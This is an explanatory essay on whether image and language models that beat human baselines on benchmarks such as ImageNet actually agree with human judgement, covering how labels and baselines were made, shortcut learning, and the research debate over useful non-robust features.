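# Does scoring above people on a benchmark mean agreeing better with human judgement?

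## What "above human level" and "agreement with human judgement" mean

Image classification is the task of naming the object in a photograph. A computer program, or model, learns the task from a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with an answer key. In 2015, a combination of models made slightly fewer errors on ImageNet, the best-known image classification benchmark, than a trained person had made on the same test. Similar claims followed for tests of reading and reasoning.

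Suppose a model names 97 of 100 photographs correctly and a trained person names 95. The model may judge photographs much as people do and make fewer mistakes. But the two extra correct answers could also come from some regularity in the photographs that no person would use, and then the model might disagree with people as soon as the photographs change. The score cannot distinguish these cases, because it only counts matches with the answer key. How to interpret it therefore depends largely on where the key came from and who the "human" in the comparison was.

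### The making of ImageNet

In *ImageNet* (2009), Deng, Dong and colleagues set out to illustrate the nouns of WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy, with "husky" under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". The collection later passed 14 million images. The benchmark is a smaller set made for an annual competition that started in 2010. From 2012 it had 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. As *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, practitioners usually use "ImageNet" to mean the 2012 competition data, and claims about beating people on ImageNet concern that set.

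The team chose each label before collecting pictures for it. For the category "whippet", they typed "whippet" into several search engines, then "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and then the equivalents in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. ImageNet (2009), the project's own presentation, lists the search engines as Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Every picture returned was given the proposed label "whippet". Only about one search result in ten was accurate, so the team hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to filter the candidates. Each worker saw a definition of a whippet and a set of pictures, and picked out the pictures that contained one, however cluttered the scene. A picture entered the collection if a convincing majority of workers picked it, and the majority needed varied by category. Deng and colleagues estimated that two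 votes out of two made it 97% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% likely that it showed a Burmese cat.

The procedure worked well by its own standard. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. But confirming that a picture contains a whippet is a different task from naming the dog unprompted. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, stress that the workers never chose between labels and did not know what the other categories were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a non-expert shown the name of one breed will probably accept a picture of a similar one, so the label in effect comes from the search query. The answer key is therefore a proxy for human judgement, made up of labels that people did not reject, and later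 reviewers disputed many of them.

Each image has one label, even if it shows several things. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a model that answers "apple" has not made much of a mistake. To make some allowance for this, the competition let a model give five names per image and counted the image as correct if any of them matched the label. The top-5 error is the fraction of images with no match, (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ, where N is the number of images and dᵢⱼ is 0 if the j-th name for image i matches the label and 1 if it does not.

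### Who the human is

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same test under stated conditions. For ImageNet, the group was two people. Russakovsky and colleagues gave them a list of the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and asked them to choose five categories per photograph. The first annotator practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 test images at roughly one a minute, and had a top-5 error of 5.1%. The second practised on 100, labelled 258, and had an error of 12.0%. GoogLeNet, the model that won the 2014 competition, had an error of 6.8% on the first annotator's images and 5.8% on the second's. GoogLeNet was therefore below human level if the first annotator is the baseline, and far above it if the second is.

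Practice explains much of the gap between the two annotators. The second annotator made nearly half of their errors because they did not notice that the right category was on the list. On the 204 images that both labelled, if an image counts as correct when either annotator got it right, the human error falls to 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet.

The 5.1% figure became "human performance". *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) reported an error of 4.94% and claimed the first published result to surpass people on the task. That result came from combining six models; the best single model had an error of 5.71% on the validation images. The combined models beat the annotator by 0.16 percentage points, or two to three images in 1,500. A sample of that size measures an error rate of about 5% only to within roughly one point either way, so the result could fairly be called a tie with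 one diligent person.

Sampling error cannot explain the later results. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning errors of 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. The textbook still gives the error of "a trained human" as about 5%, although researchers have since tested five people on ImageNet.

The models' particular strengths are perhaps more telling than their margin over people. About 37% of the first annotator's errors were confusions between similar breeds or species, and another 24% came from not knowing that a category existed. Most of the human error on ImageNet therefore came from unfamiliarity with the category list, which includes some 120 kinds of dog, and had little to do with seeing. He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Their system could tell a komondor from other dogs, but it failed on 38%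 of the images labelled "spotlight", many of which require some understanding of the scene.

The scoring rule can change a human baseline as much as the choice of people does. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, gave 1,729 people puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. On the harder half of the puzzles, the average person solved 47.8% with one attempt, 60.2% with two and 64.2% with three. At least one of the ten or so people who tried each puzzle solved it in 98.8% of cases. A model that scored 62% would therefore be above human level if people get two attempts, below it if they get three, and far below it if the standard is whether anyone in a group of about ten can solve the puzzle. The 64.2% figure is itself uncertain because many participants dropped out. LeGris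 and colleagues put it between 55.9%, if abandoned puzzles count as failures, and 68.9%, if they count as successes.

Human baselines for language tests have had the same problem. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems at the time outscored people on six of them. The systems had answered every test question, but on most tasks people had answered a sample of 100, or 3% of the test for one task. The human score was a majority vote among five workers on several tasks and an average of individuals on another. Workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues conclude that such comparisons put people at a disadvantage and help the systems. That seems right about the pay but less clearly right about the voting, since a majority vote of five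 people tends to score higher than a typical member of the group.

One remedy is to disclose how the human baseline was obtained. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires developers who cite a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and under what conditions they worked. Another remedy is to leave the baseline out, as *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which AI systems build financial spreadsheets, does. Its stated reason is that a human pass rate would depend on how experienced the people tested were, how much time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work, and that there is no standard choice of these conditions. Leaving the baseline out is defensible, but it means that "above human level" has no definite meaning on that benchmark.

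### Features and distribution shift

Even a good baseline does not show how a model gets its answers. A feature is any property of the input that a system can use to predict the answer. For example, a grocer sorting avocados into ripe and unripe goes by their colour and how they give under her thumb. A sorting machine might instead use how the skin reflects infrared light, which she cannot see, or the stickers, which she can see but would never think relevant. Infrared reflectance and stickers are both non-human features, meaning that they predict the answer but people do not use them.

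They are not equally trustworthy, though. Suppose infrared reflectance tracks ripeness in any avocado, but the stickers work only because one supplier happened to put green ones on the riper crates. The sticker is then a dataset-specific feature, which predicts the answer key only because of how someone collected the data. When the shop changes supplier, the machine that relies on stickers fails and the infrared machine keeps working. Such a difference between a model's training data and its test data is called a distribution shift. So a non-human feature is not automatically bad, and good performance after a shift does not prove that a model works as people do.

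ImageNet also seems to let models score well by learning quirks of the dataset. Photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German military helmet, often show a soldier whose uniform takes up far more of the picture. People tend to name the uniform as the main object, but models still answer "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that models have learned that uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", while the helmet is not common in pictures labelled "military uniform". This improves their accuracy on ImageNet but may well not help on other photographs.

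Researchers have built test sets to create such shifts on purpose. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) describes several for ImageNet, including one made up of sketches and paintings and one that repeats the original collection procedure as closely as possible. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that models for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, did not reliably handle even small variations in the data.

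### Three senses of agreement

A higher score can require less agreement with people. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) put 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, on matters such as irony, morals and social situations, to 117 people. On average, participants matched the answer key 69.7% of the time. They matched it only 45% of the time on a task about whether a remark is supportive, where guessing would give 50%. The key labelled the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but participants on average rated it 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. A model with a perfect score on that task would disagree with the participants more often than not.

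It is therefore better to measure agreement with people directly, but the several ways of doing so measure different things. One is to show people the model's answer and ask whether it is correct. This measures acceptance, which can be high even where the model's answer differs from the answer key. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), for example, people on average preferred the models' answers to the original labels. Another way is to check whether the model fails on the same items as people, which measures shared mistakes. A third is to check whether the model reaches its answers from the same properties that people use, which measures shared features.

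An invented example with ten photographs shows how scoring above human level can differ from agreeing with human judgement. Photographs 1 to 3 each show two objects, such as a desk with a monitor on it. Photographs 4 to 6 show small household objects, and 7 to 10 show dogs of rare breeds. A person who goes by the shape and parts of each object gets the first six right and all four dogs wrong. Three models take the same test.

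Model A labels the dogs and household objects correctly, but in photographs 1 to 3 it names the object that is not in the answer key. Reviewers accept "monitor" as readily as "desk". Model A uses fine patterns in the image that people cannot see.

Model B has learned to rely on photographers' watermarks. Photographs 8 to 10 have none, so it fails on them, and reviewers find its answers ("teapot", "bus") absurd.

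Model C identifies objects by their shape and parts, as the person does. Its training included so many dogs that it gets the breeds right, but it included few household objects, so the model calls a thimble a bucket.

| | Correct by the key | Answers that reviewers accept | Mistakes that the person also makes | Same features as the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 of 10 | – | – | – |
| Model A | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | no |
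| Model B | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 3 | no |
| Model C | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 3 | yes |

All three models are above human level by the same margin, but each agrees with the person in only one sense. Reviewers can judge whether a model's answers are acceptable, and comparing answers item by item can show whether it makes the same mistakes as the person. Neither method would reveal whether a model relies on the watermarks, so someone has to alter the photographs and see whether the answers change. Ying and colleagues draw a related distinction between "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, and "human-like" ones, which also match their patterns of error and uncertainty. They add that a system might produce human-like judgements from entirely non-human internal representations, which roughly describes Model B.

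On the 1,500 ImageNet photographs that the first annotator labelled, the annotator made 76 mistakes and GoogLeNet made 102. They both got 30 of the same images wrong, whereas only about five would have coincided if their mistakes had been unrelated. A few of the shared mistakes may come from errors in the answer key, since a wrong label tends to count against both. GoogLeNet still avoided most of the annotator's mistakes. The two may also have relied on different features, since about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved very small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, and none of the annotator's did. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute this to people's use of context, which lets a person infer the quill from a few barely visible feathers near a hand.

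## Where accuracy above the human level can come from

A model can avoid a person's mistakes in several ways, some of which rely only on features that people can also see. For example, the ImageNet categories Norfolk terrier and Norwich terrier differ mainly in their ears, which fold over on the Norfolk and stand up on the Norwich. A person who knows this will still mislabel a few photographs through haste. A model trained on many people's labels can average out such slips, because different people slip on different photographs. Most people, however, have never heard the rule about ears, so a model that has learned it will be more accurate than they are, even though they can see the ears perfectly well.

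The model might also pick up a fine pattern in the coat that differs between the breeds. That would be a real regularity that people cannot see, like the infrared light that the avocado-sorting machine uses. Or perhaps most of the photos of Norwich terriers in the dataset come from one breeder's website and show the same red kennel wall. The wall would then be a dataset-specific feature.

Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a dataset-specific feature. It happens because training favours whatever predicts the labels, and nothing in the training data marks the wall as less trustworthy than the ears. The test photographs usually come from the same collection, so relying on the wall raises the test score too. The line between dataset-specific and generally useful features is not always sharp. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*,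 mention a model that might associate green backgrounds with frogs. Frogs do live among green plants, so this feature would still help with some photographs from elsewhere, though not with photographs of frogs on a laboratory bench.

The four sources lead to different predictions:

| Source of the gain | Does it survive a new test set? | Would an informed person accept the answer? | Do the model's mistakes resemble people's? |
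|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Yes | Yes | Partly: the model keeps the mistakes that most people make and loses individual slips |
| Greater knowledge | Yes, if the new items call for the same knowledge | Yes | Not on items where the knowledge matters |
| Real regularities that people cannot see | Yes, unless the new images lack the fine detail | Yes, if they can check the answer in some other way | No |
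| Dataset-specific features | No, unless the new set has the same quirk | Only where the answer key is itself right | No, except by coincidence |

In the table, whether people would accept answers that rest on dataset-specific features depends on what those features predict. If the model answers "Norwich terrier" because of the kennel wall and the dog is one, a breeder will accept the answer even though the reason is bad. People will object only where the feature predicts a quirk of the answer key, as with the photographs of soldiers labelled "pickelhaube". Acceptance on the original test set is therefore a weak test for shortcut learning. The table also gives almost the same predictions for greater knowledge as for real regularities that people cannot see. Telling these two apart requires identifying the feature and finding out whether people can learn to use it.

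### Averaging and knowledge

Averaging people's answers can make a model much more accurate than individual people. Suppose three people answer a yes/no question, each is right 80% of the time, and they make mistakes independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five people, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. A model that reproduces the majority of three scores almost ten points higher than each of them without relying on any non-human feature.

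The model needs only one label for each item. If a labeller gets a fifth of the photographs wrong at random, the most common label among similar photographs is still the right one. A model that learns the most common label will make fewer mistakes than the labeller.

If the answer key is itself the majority vote of the three people, the gap between the model and a person looks larger than it is. The model scores 100%, although the key is wrong on 10.4% of the questions. A fourth person as accurate as the other three agrees with the key only 73.8% of the time (0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104).

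People's mistakes are rarely independent, though. Suppose everyone gets the same one question in ten wrong, and each person is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority of three is then right 86.9% of the time, and adding more voters can never raise that above 90%. Voting can even lower accuracy. If each person has only a 40% chance of getting a question right, the majority of three has a 35.2% chance.

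Averaging people's answers would probably improve accuracy on ImageNet less than the simple calculation suggests. Most of the first annotator's errors came from unfamiliar breeds and categories, and other amateurs would share many of them. A hundred people who don't know that the ears distinguish Norfolk from Norwich terriers will do little better by voting than one of them would alone. Averaging did help the models, though, and the 2015 result that passed the annotator came from combining six of them.

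Greater knowledge can correct mistakes that most people share. ImageNet's training set has about 1,200 photographs per category, whereas the annotators had 13 examples of each to look at. A model can very likely learn more about terriers from the larger set. A dog-show judge could learn the same things, so a terrier's ears are still a human feature even if nobody in the baseline group used them. Whether a feature counts as "human" therefore depends partly on which humans one has in mind.

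### Does superhuman accuracy require non-human features?

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) say in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that they believe a machine with superhuman accuracy is "bound to use features that humans do not use", so its behaviour should generally diverge from people's. They do not test this.

A model can be more accurate than people without using anything they can't see. A model that reproduces a majority vote is more accurate than any of the voters, though it uses only the information they use. One that has learned to tell terriers apart by their ears is more accurate than most people, and anyone could see the differences it relies on. Neither case is unusual, because many answer keys are majority votes and training sets contain far more examples than a person will ever study.

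The prediction about behaviour holds up better, but for a different reason. In the example with three independent labellers, a fourth person is wrong on 20% of the questions and the majority-vote model on 10.4%. They are both wrong on 2.1%, the overlap expected by chance. The model's mistakes are therefore independent of the fourth person's, even though it uses no feature that she does not. Any two people's mistakes are also independent of each other. If people's mistakes are mostly random slips, a model whose mistakes differ from theirs may still be using their features.

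The claim is more plausible for the test that Wolff and colleagues used, which consists mainly of distorted photographs of everyday things in 16 broad categories, such as dogs, knives and trucks. People averaged 72% on it, and a version of OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and their captions from the web, reached 78%. Knowing breeds doesn't help when the answer is just "dog", so the remaining explanations are averaging and non-human features. But people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds before a noise pattern replaced it, so some of the model's advantage may come from features that people would use if they had more time to look. Fine detail seems to account for part of the advantage, since blurring the pictures lowered the model's accuracy to 72% and made its mistakes more like people's.

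### Useful features that people cannot see

So a model can have superhuman accuracy without using non-human features. The best-known evidence on whether models do use them comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed, usually too slightly for people to notice, in a way that makes a model give a wrong answer. In one case, a network correctly recognised a panda but classified it as a gibbon after such a change. Researchers had often treated these failures as aberrations caused by chance fluctuations in the training data or by the large number of pixels in an image.

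Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed another explanation. On their account, models rely on features that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. They define this for a task with two classes, in which the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f assigns a number to each image x, scaled so that it averages zero and has a variance of one over the data. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it is correlated with the label to at least that degree:

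E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over the data. Now let an adversary add to each image the worst change δ from an allowed set Δ(x), such as all changes below a certain size. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it stays correlated with the label even then:

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

The symbol "inf" means the lowest value the adversary can reach. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

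Suppose Norwich terriers have the label +1 and Norfolks −1, and a feature based on the ears is +1 for 80% of Norwiches and −1 for the rest, with the reverse for Norfolks. Its correlation with the label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the allowed changes can shift the feature by at most 0.3, its worst-case correlation is 0.3, so it is robustly useful. A second feature, based on a faint coat pattern, is just as informative, but the same changes can shift it by 2. Its worst-case correlation is −1.4, so the adversary can make it indicate the wrong breed. Without an adversary the two features are equally useful, and nothing in ordinary training favours the ears.

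At each step, adversarial training exposes the model to the worst allowed change to the input and trains it to answer correctly anyway, so features that the change can reverse are no longer useful. Models trained this way are a useful comparison because they rely mainly on robust features.

People hardly notice the changes that reverse a non-robust feature, so a non-robust feature is normally a non-human one. But some non-human features are robust. The red kennel wall, for example, is easy to see, and a tiny change to the pixels would not hide it.

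Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are predictive by themselves by building training sets in which almost nothing else could help a model predict the labels. They first trained an ordinary model. For each training image, they then picked a target class, adjusted the pixels slightly until the model classified the image as that class, and relabelled the image to match. For example, a photograph of a dog that the model now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", although it still looked like a dog to a person. They trained a second model from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their original labels.

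They did this in two ways. In one version they chose the target class at random, so an image's visible content gave the second model almost no information about its label. In the other they used a fixed rule. For example, every dog might be labelled "horse". The visible features were then consistently paired with the wrong label, so a model that learned them would classify ordinary dogs as horses.

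| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The result for the fixed rule is more striking, despite the lower accuracy, because the second model classified over 40% of ordinary photographs correctly even though every visible feature in its training set was misleading.

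Different networks also appear to learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-rule images. The better a design learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples made for the original model also fooled ordinary networks of that design. This would be hard to explain if each network's weaknesses were unrelated to those of the others.

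### Objections to the experiment

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies from Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues. Three of the comments bear on whether the second model learned from features that people cannot see.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations had carried faint traces of visible features into the images. If making a dog look like an aeroplane to the model also makes the picture slightly bluer, the second model could learn to associate blue skies with aeroplanes. To check, he trained a classifier on only ten simple features that small changes provably could not reverse. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where guessing gives 10%, it reached 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with the fixed rule. Leaked visible features therefore explain some of the accuracy in the random version, and possibly a good deal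 of it, since more complex features might have leaked as well. Goh found no leakage in the fixed-rule version and thought it plausible that non-robust features explain most of its accuracy.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing useful. He looked for alterations that would fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. When he limited how much any single pixel could change, his alterations made a newly trained network give the target answer only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for the standard method. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his alterations, the second model got 2.5% of ordinary images right, against 23.7% with standard ones, so it had learned almost nothing from them. He also described an artificial task, telling nearly black images from nearly white ones, which had no invisible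 feature that could explain fragility. A network trained on it still became extremely fragile because it fitted its training images too closely. This effect depended on both the random noise in the images' pixels and the wrong labels on a tenth of them.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted this. They replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features, and that their argument only required some such features to exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and uses the name "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly use non-robust features. The concession does little to weaken the explanation of high scores, because a bug that predicts nothing cannot raise accuracy on ordinary images.

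Nakkiran's second model, trained with standard alterations, gave the correct answer for 23.7% of ordinary images, but for 40.4% it gave the wrong answer that the visible features suggested. When he limited the total size of the change instead, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Networks evidently learn both kinds of feature, and which kind dominates depends on how the researcher alters the images.

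He also objected that the definition does not pick out anything special about a dataset, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that gives the same values on all the data. For example, one could add a fragile pixel pattern that has nothing to do with the breed to "upright ears". The sum would count as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive value lies in the ears. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that the experiment rules them out as the explanation. If the features were such mixtures, the alteration would reverse only the irrelevant pattern and leave the ears attached to the wrong label, so the second model would fail on ordinary dogs. This seems a good answer, but it means the evidence for useful non-robust features rests on the experiment and not on the definition.

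Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the alterations were unnecessary. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, until it classified 63.1% of test images correctly. He then kept only the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, used its wrong answers as their labels, and left the pixels unchanged. A new network trained on only these images classified 49.7% of ordinary test images correctly. In another variant, a network trained on photographs of clothes, which another network had labelled as digits, classified handwritten digits with 91.04% accuracy. Wallace attributes this to distillation, the transfer of what one model has learned to another through its answers. A model's mistakes carry information about the features it uses, so a second model can learn those features from them.

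Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis, because the second model can do well on ordinary images only if it recovers useful features. They added that Nakkiran's images also had labels consistent with a trained model's answers, but nothing useful passed to the second model. Both points are sound. Wallace's experiment still shows that learning from apparently wrong labels is not in itself a sign of invisible features, because the recovered feature could be as visible as a green background. The fixed-rule version remains the best evidence for invisible features, because the visible features in that version mislead the second model.

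Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later objected, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, that truly useful features, such as those people use, should help under many methods of training. Ilyas and colleagues had looked only at supervised learning, in which a model learns from labels. Li and colleagues added three methods that learn from images without labels: recognising two altered copies of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing noise. For each method, they trained one model on images with only robust features and another on images with only non-robust ones. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each model had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images.

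On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small images in 200 classes, non-robust features did reasonably well under supervised learning, at 0.645, but fell to 0.074 in the method that matches copies of a picture. For the same two methods, the ratios for robust features were 0.880 and 0.775. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

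This result limits the scope of the original finding but does not overturn it. Training a model to fill in missing patches does little to teach it a faint pattern that matters only for telling two classes apart, but the pattern is just as predictive when the model fails to learn it. The comparison suggests that a model's reliance on invisible features depends on how it was trained, so the 2019 figures may not apply to later models, many of which learn partly or wholly without hand-made labels.

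### How much accuracy these features add

The experiments with relabelled images show that a model can answer fairly accurately using non-robust features alone, but not how much an ordinary model gains from them when it can also use visible features. Comparing ordinary models with adversarially trained ones is one way to estimate that gain.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on five sets of small medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They first repeated the random-target experiment. Non-robust features alone gave 59.24% accuracy on microscope images of tissue, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, compared with 50% for guessing. On the tissue images, an ordinary model that could use all features reached 88.55%, and an adversarially trained one reached 76.08%. Across the five sets, adversarial training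 lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of the same network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in *Natural Jammers*. Both versions were right on 66.14% of the images and both were wrong on 19.57%. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.00%, and the adversarially trained one alone on 4.28%, so the ordinary network was more accurate by 5.7 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 10.00% to non-robust features that help the ordinary network, and the 4.28% to non-robust features that mislead it even on unaltered photographs.

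To support this, they filtered out fine detail. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% on the images that only it had got right, and a milder filter raised its accuracy from 0% to 31.8% on those that only the other network had got right. Part of this may be a selection effect, since an accuracy of 100% can only fall and one of 0% can only rise. Borderline photographs, on which any small disturbance might change the answer, would show the same pattern. Consistent with this, they also found that cropping 2% from the edges took about a third of the images out of the group that only the ordinary network got wrong, but brought about as many new ones into it.

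These comparisons are rough, because adversarial training might lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to invisible features, and two ordinary networks would also disagree on some photographs. Still, an advantage of several points is large compared with the 0.16 points by which the first "superhuman" result on ImageNet beat the annotator. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Zhang and colleagues counted only the network's first answer and the older comparison allowed five. Non-robust features could plausibly account for a 0.16-point margin, but so could the network being better at distinguishing dog breeds.

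### Real patterns and quirks of a dataset

Ilyas and colleagues tested their models on images from the same collections as the training images, so their experiment cannot distinguish whether the features people cannot see are real regularities or specific to the dataset. The invisible pattern that marks a Norwich terrier might be in its coat, or it might be a trace of how one website compresses its photographs. Either would raise the score on the original test set.

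Mouton and colleagues also tested their medical models on images with added noise, blur, compression and changes in contrast. The ordinary models did much worse than the adversarially trained ones on most of the datasets. On the tissue images, accuracy was 24.89% for the ordinary model and 45.78% for the adversarially trained one. On a set of retinal scans, the figures were 27.72% and 60.90%. This is good evidence that invisible features are fragile, but weaker evidence that they are quirks of the dataset, because blur would remove a real pattern in the tissue just as it would remove a trace of the scanner.

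There is a philosophical case for taking such features seriously. Many birds have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, and they see contrasts in plumage that people cannot. These contrasts are real, and a biologist who ignored them might never understand a mating display. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that some features strike people as natural because noticing them helped their ancestors to survive. If so, people have some reason to trust the features they notice, but no reason to think that only these are worth tracking. Machine learning may already use features that people don't notice in some fields. AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, outperformed expert groups at its first competition. It may have relied on patterns spread along the whole protein chain that no biochemist could follow, though this is speculation.

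Besides real patterns and random noise, there are artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the way an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. A naive listener will think the horn itself has changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed. Non-robust features might be artefacts of this sort, useful for prediction but easy to misread until someone knows where they come from.

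One standard way to detect an artefact is to test the same question with several independent methods and see whether the pattern recurs. By that standard, the evidence on non-robust features is mixed. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks of different designs seem to learn similar ones when trained on the same labels, but the features lose most of their value under the other training methods that Li and colleagues tried. A more direct test would use photographs or scans from an independent source, which Mouton and colleagues suggest as a useful next step for medical images.

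## People reviewing model answers and dataset labels

Researchers can use a benchmark's original photographs to ask people whether they accept a model's answers. Several teams have done this with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, on which most published scores are based. Photographs from an independent source would show whether a model's features work elsewhere.

### What a picture contains and what it mainly shows

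Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 validation images, ten from each category. Untrained people cannot choose among 1,000 categories, so the team first drew up a list of likely labels for each image. Each list contained the official label and the top five predictions from each of ten models, ranging from weak to strong. Removing repeats left about 14 labels per image.

Mechanical Turk workers reviewed the labels in two tasks. The CONTAINS task copied the original ImageNet procedure, showing workers a grid of 48 images and one label, and asking them to tick the images that matched. Nine workers saw each grid, and the share who ticked an image is the label's selection frequency for that image. In the CLASSIFY task, workers saw a single image with its most plausible labels. They chose one label for each distinct object and then identified the main object. This task covered the 6,761 images whose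 labels were still in some doubt after the first task.

This gave two measures of a model's answers: how often workers agree that the object the model names is in the picture, and how often most workers consider it the main object. The team scored the official labels the same way for comparison.

More accurate models did better on both measures, by more than their closer agreement with the official labels could explain, so their wrong answers were evidently more sensible too. For the best models, workers were almost as likely to accept the model's answer as the official label.

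Some of this near-tie is automatic, because people accept identical answers equally often and the most accurate model in the study matched the official label on 84.6% of the validation images. The informative images are the remaining 15% or so, where workers judged many of the supposedly wrong answers valid.

The official labels are also a modest standard. Workers' choice of main object matched the official label on only about 80% of images, although that label was always among the options. The CONTAINS task is also a leading question. On nearly 40% of images, workers ticked some other label at least as often as the official one, and they chose far fewer labels when they saw the options side by side. A high selection frequency therefore means that an answer looks plausible, but not necessarily that it is right.

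More than a fifth of the images showed objects from two or more categories. By the official label, models were over ten percentage points less accurate on these images. The gap nearly disappeared when the team counted an answer as correct if it named any of the objects. This measure is multi-label accuracy, the share of images for which the answer matches any label that reviewers judged valid:

(1/N) Σᵢ [pᵢ ∈ Lᵢ]

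Here pᵢ is the model's single answer for image i, Lᵢ is the set of valid labels, and the bracket is 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 if not. The competition's five-guess rule was meant to solve the same problem, but it is more lenient. When a recent model's first guess missed the official label and a later guess matched it, the first guess had named another object in the image in only about 20% of cases. In the rest, the five-guess rule mostly counted ordinary mistakes as correct.

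### Guessing which object the label names

Multi-label accuracy gives a model credit for naming an object in the image other than the official label, but it doesn't explain why models name the official one as often as they do. Tsipras and colleagues found 2,156 images with several objects, and on 650 of them most workers chose a main object other than the official label. A model that recognised every object but couldn't tell which one the label referred to could only pick one at random. The models matched the official label far more often than random picking would, so they must have learned something about how ImageNet labels its images.

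The "pickelhaube" photographs, in which workers accepted both the helmet and the uniform but usually chose the uniform as the main object, show how this could happen. Suppose, using invented figures, that 900 of the 1,200 training images labelled "pickelhaube" also show a military uniform, and that 60 of the 1,200 labelled "military uniform" also show a pickelhaube. Then 94% of the 960 images that show both are labelled "pickelhaube". A model that has learned this pattern will predict "pickelhaube" whenever it detects both, however small the helmet is. For the "pickelhaube" photographs, that prediction matches the official label and is acceptable in the CONTAINS task, but it usually differs from the main object workers chose.

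People can see the helmet and use it as a feature. The workers didn't know the labelling habit, but a person who knew it could score just as well as the models. So the case shows that part of the models' accuracy comes from learning labelling habits, but not that they recognise helmets in a way people can't.

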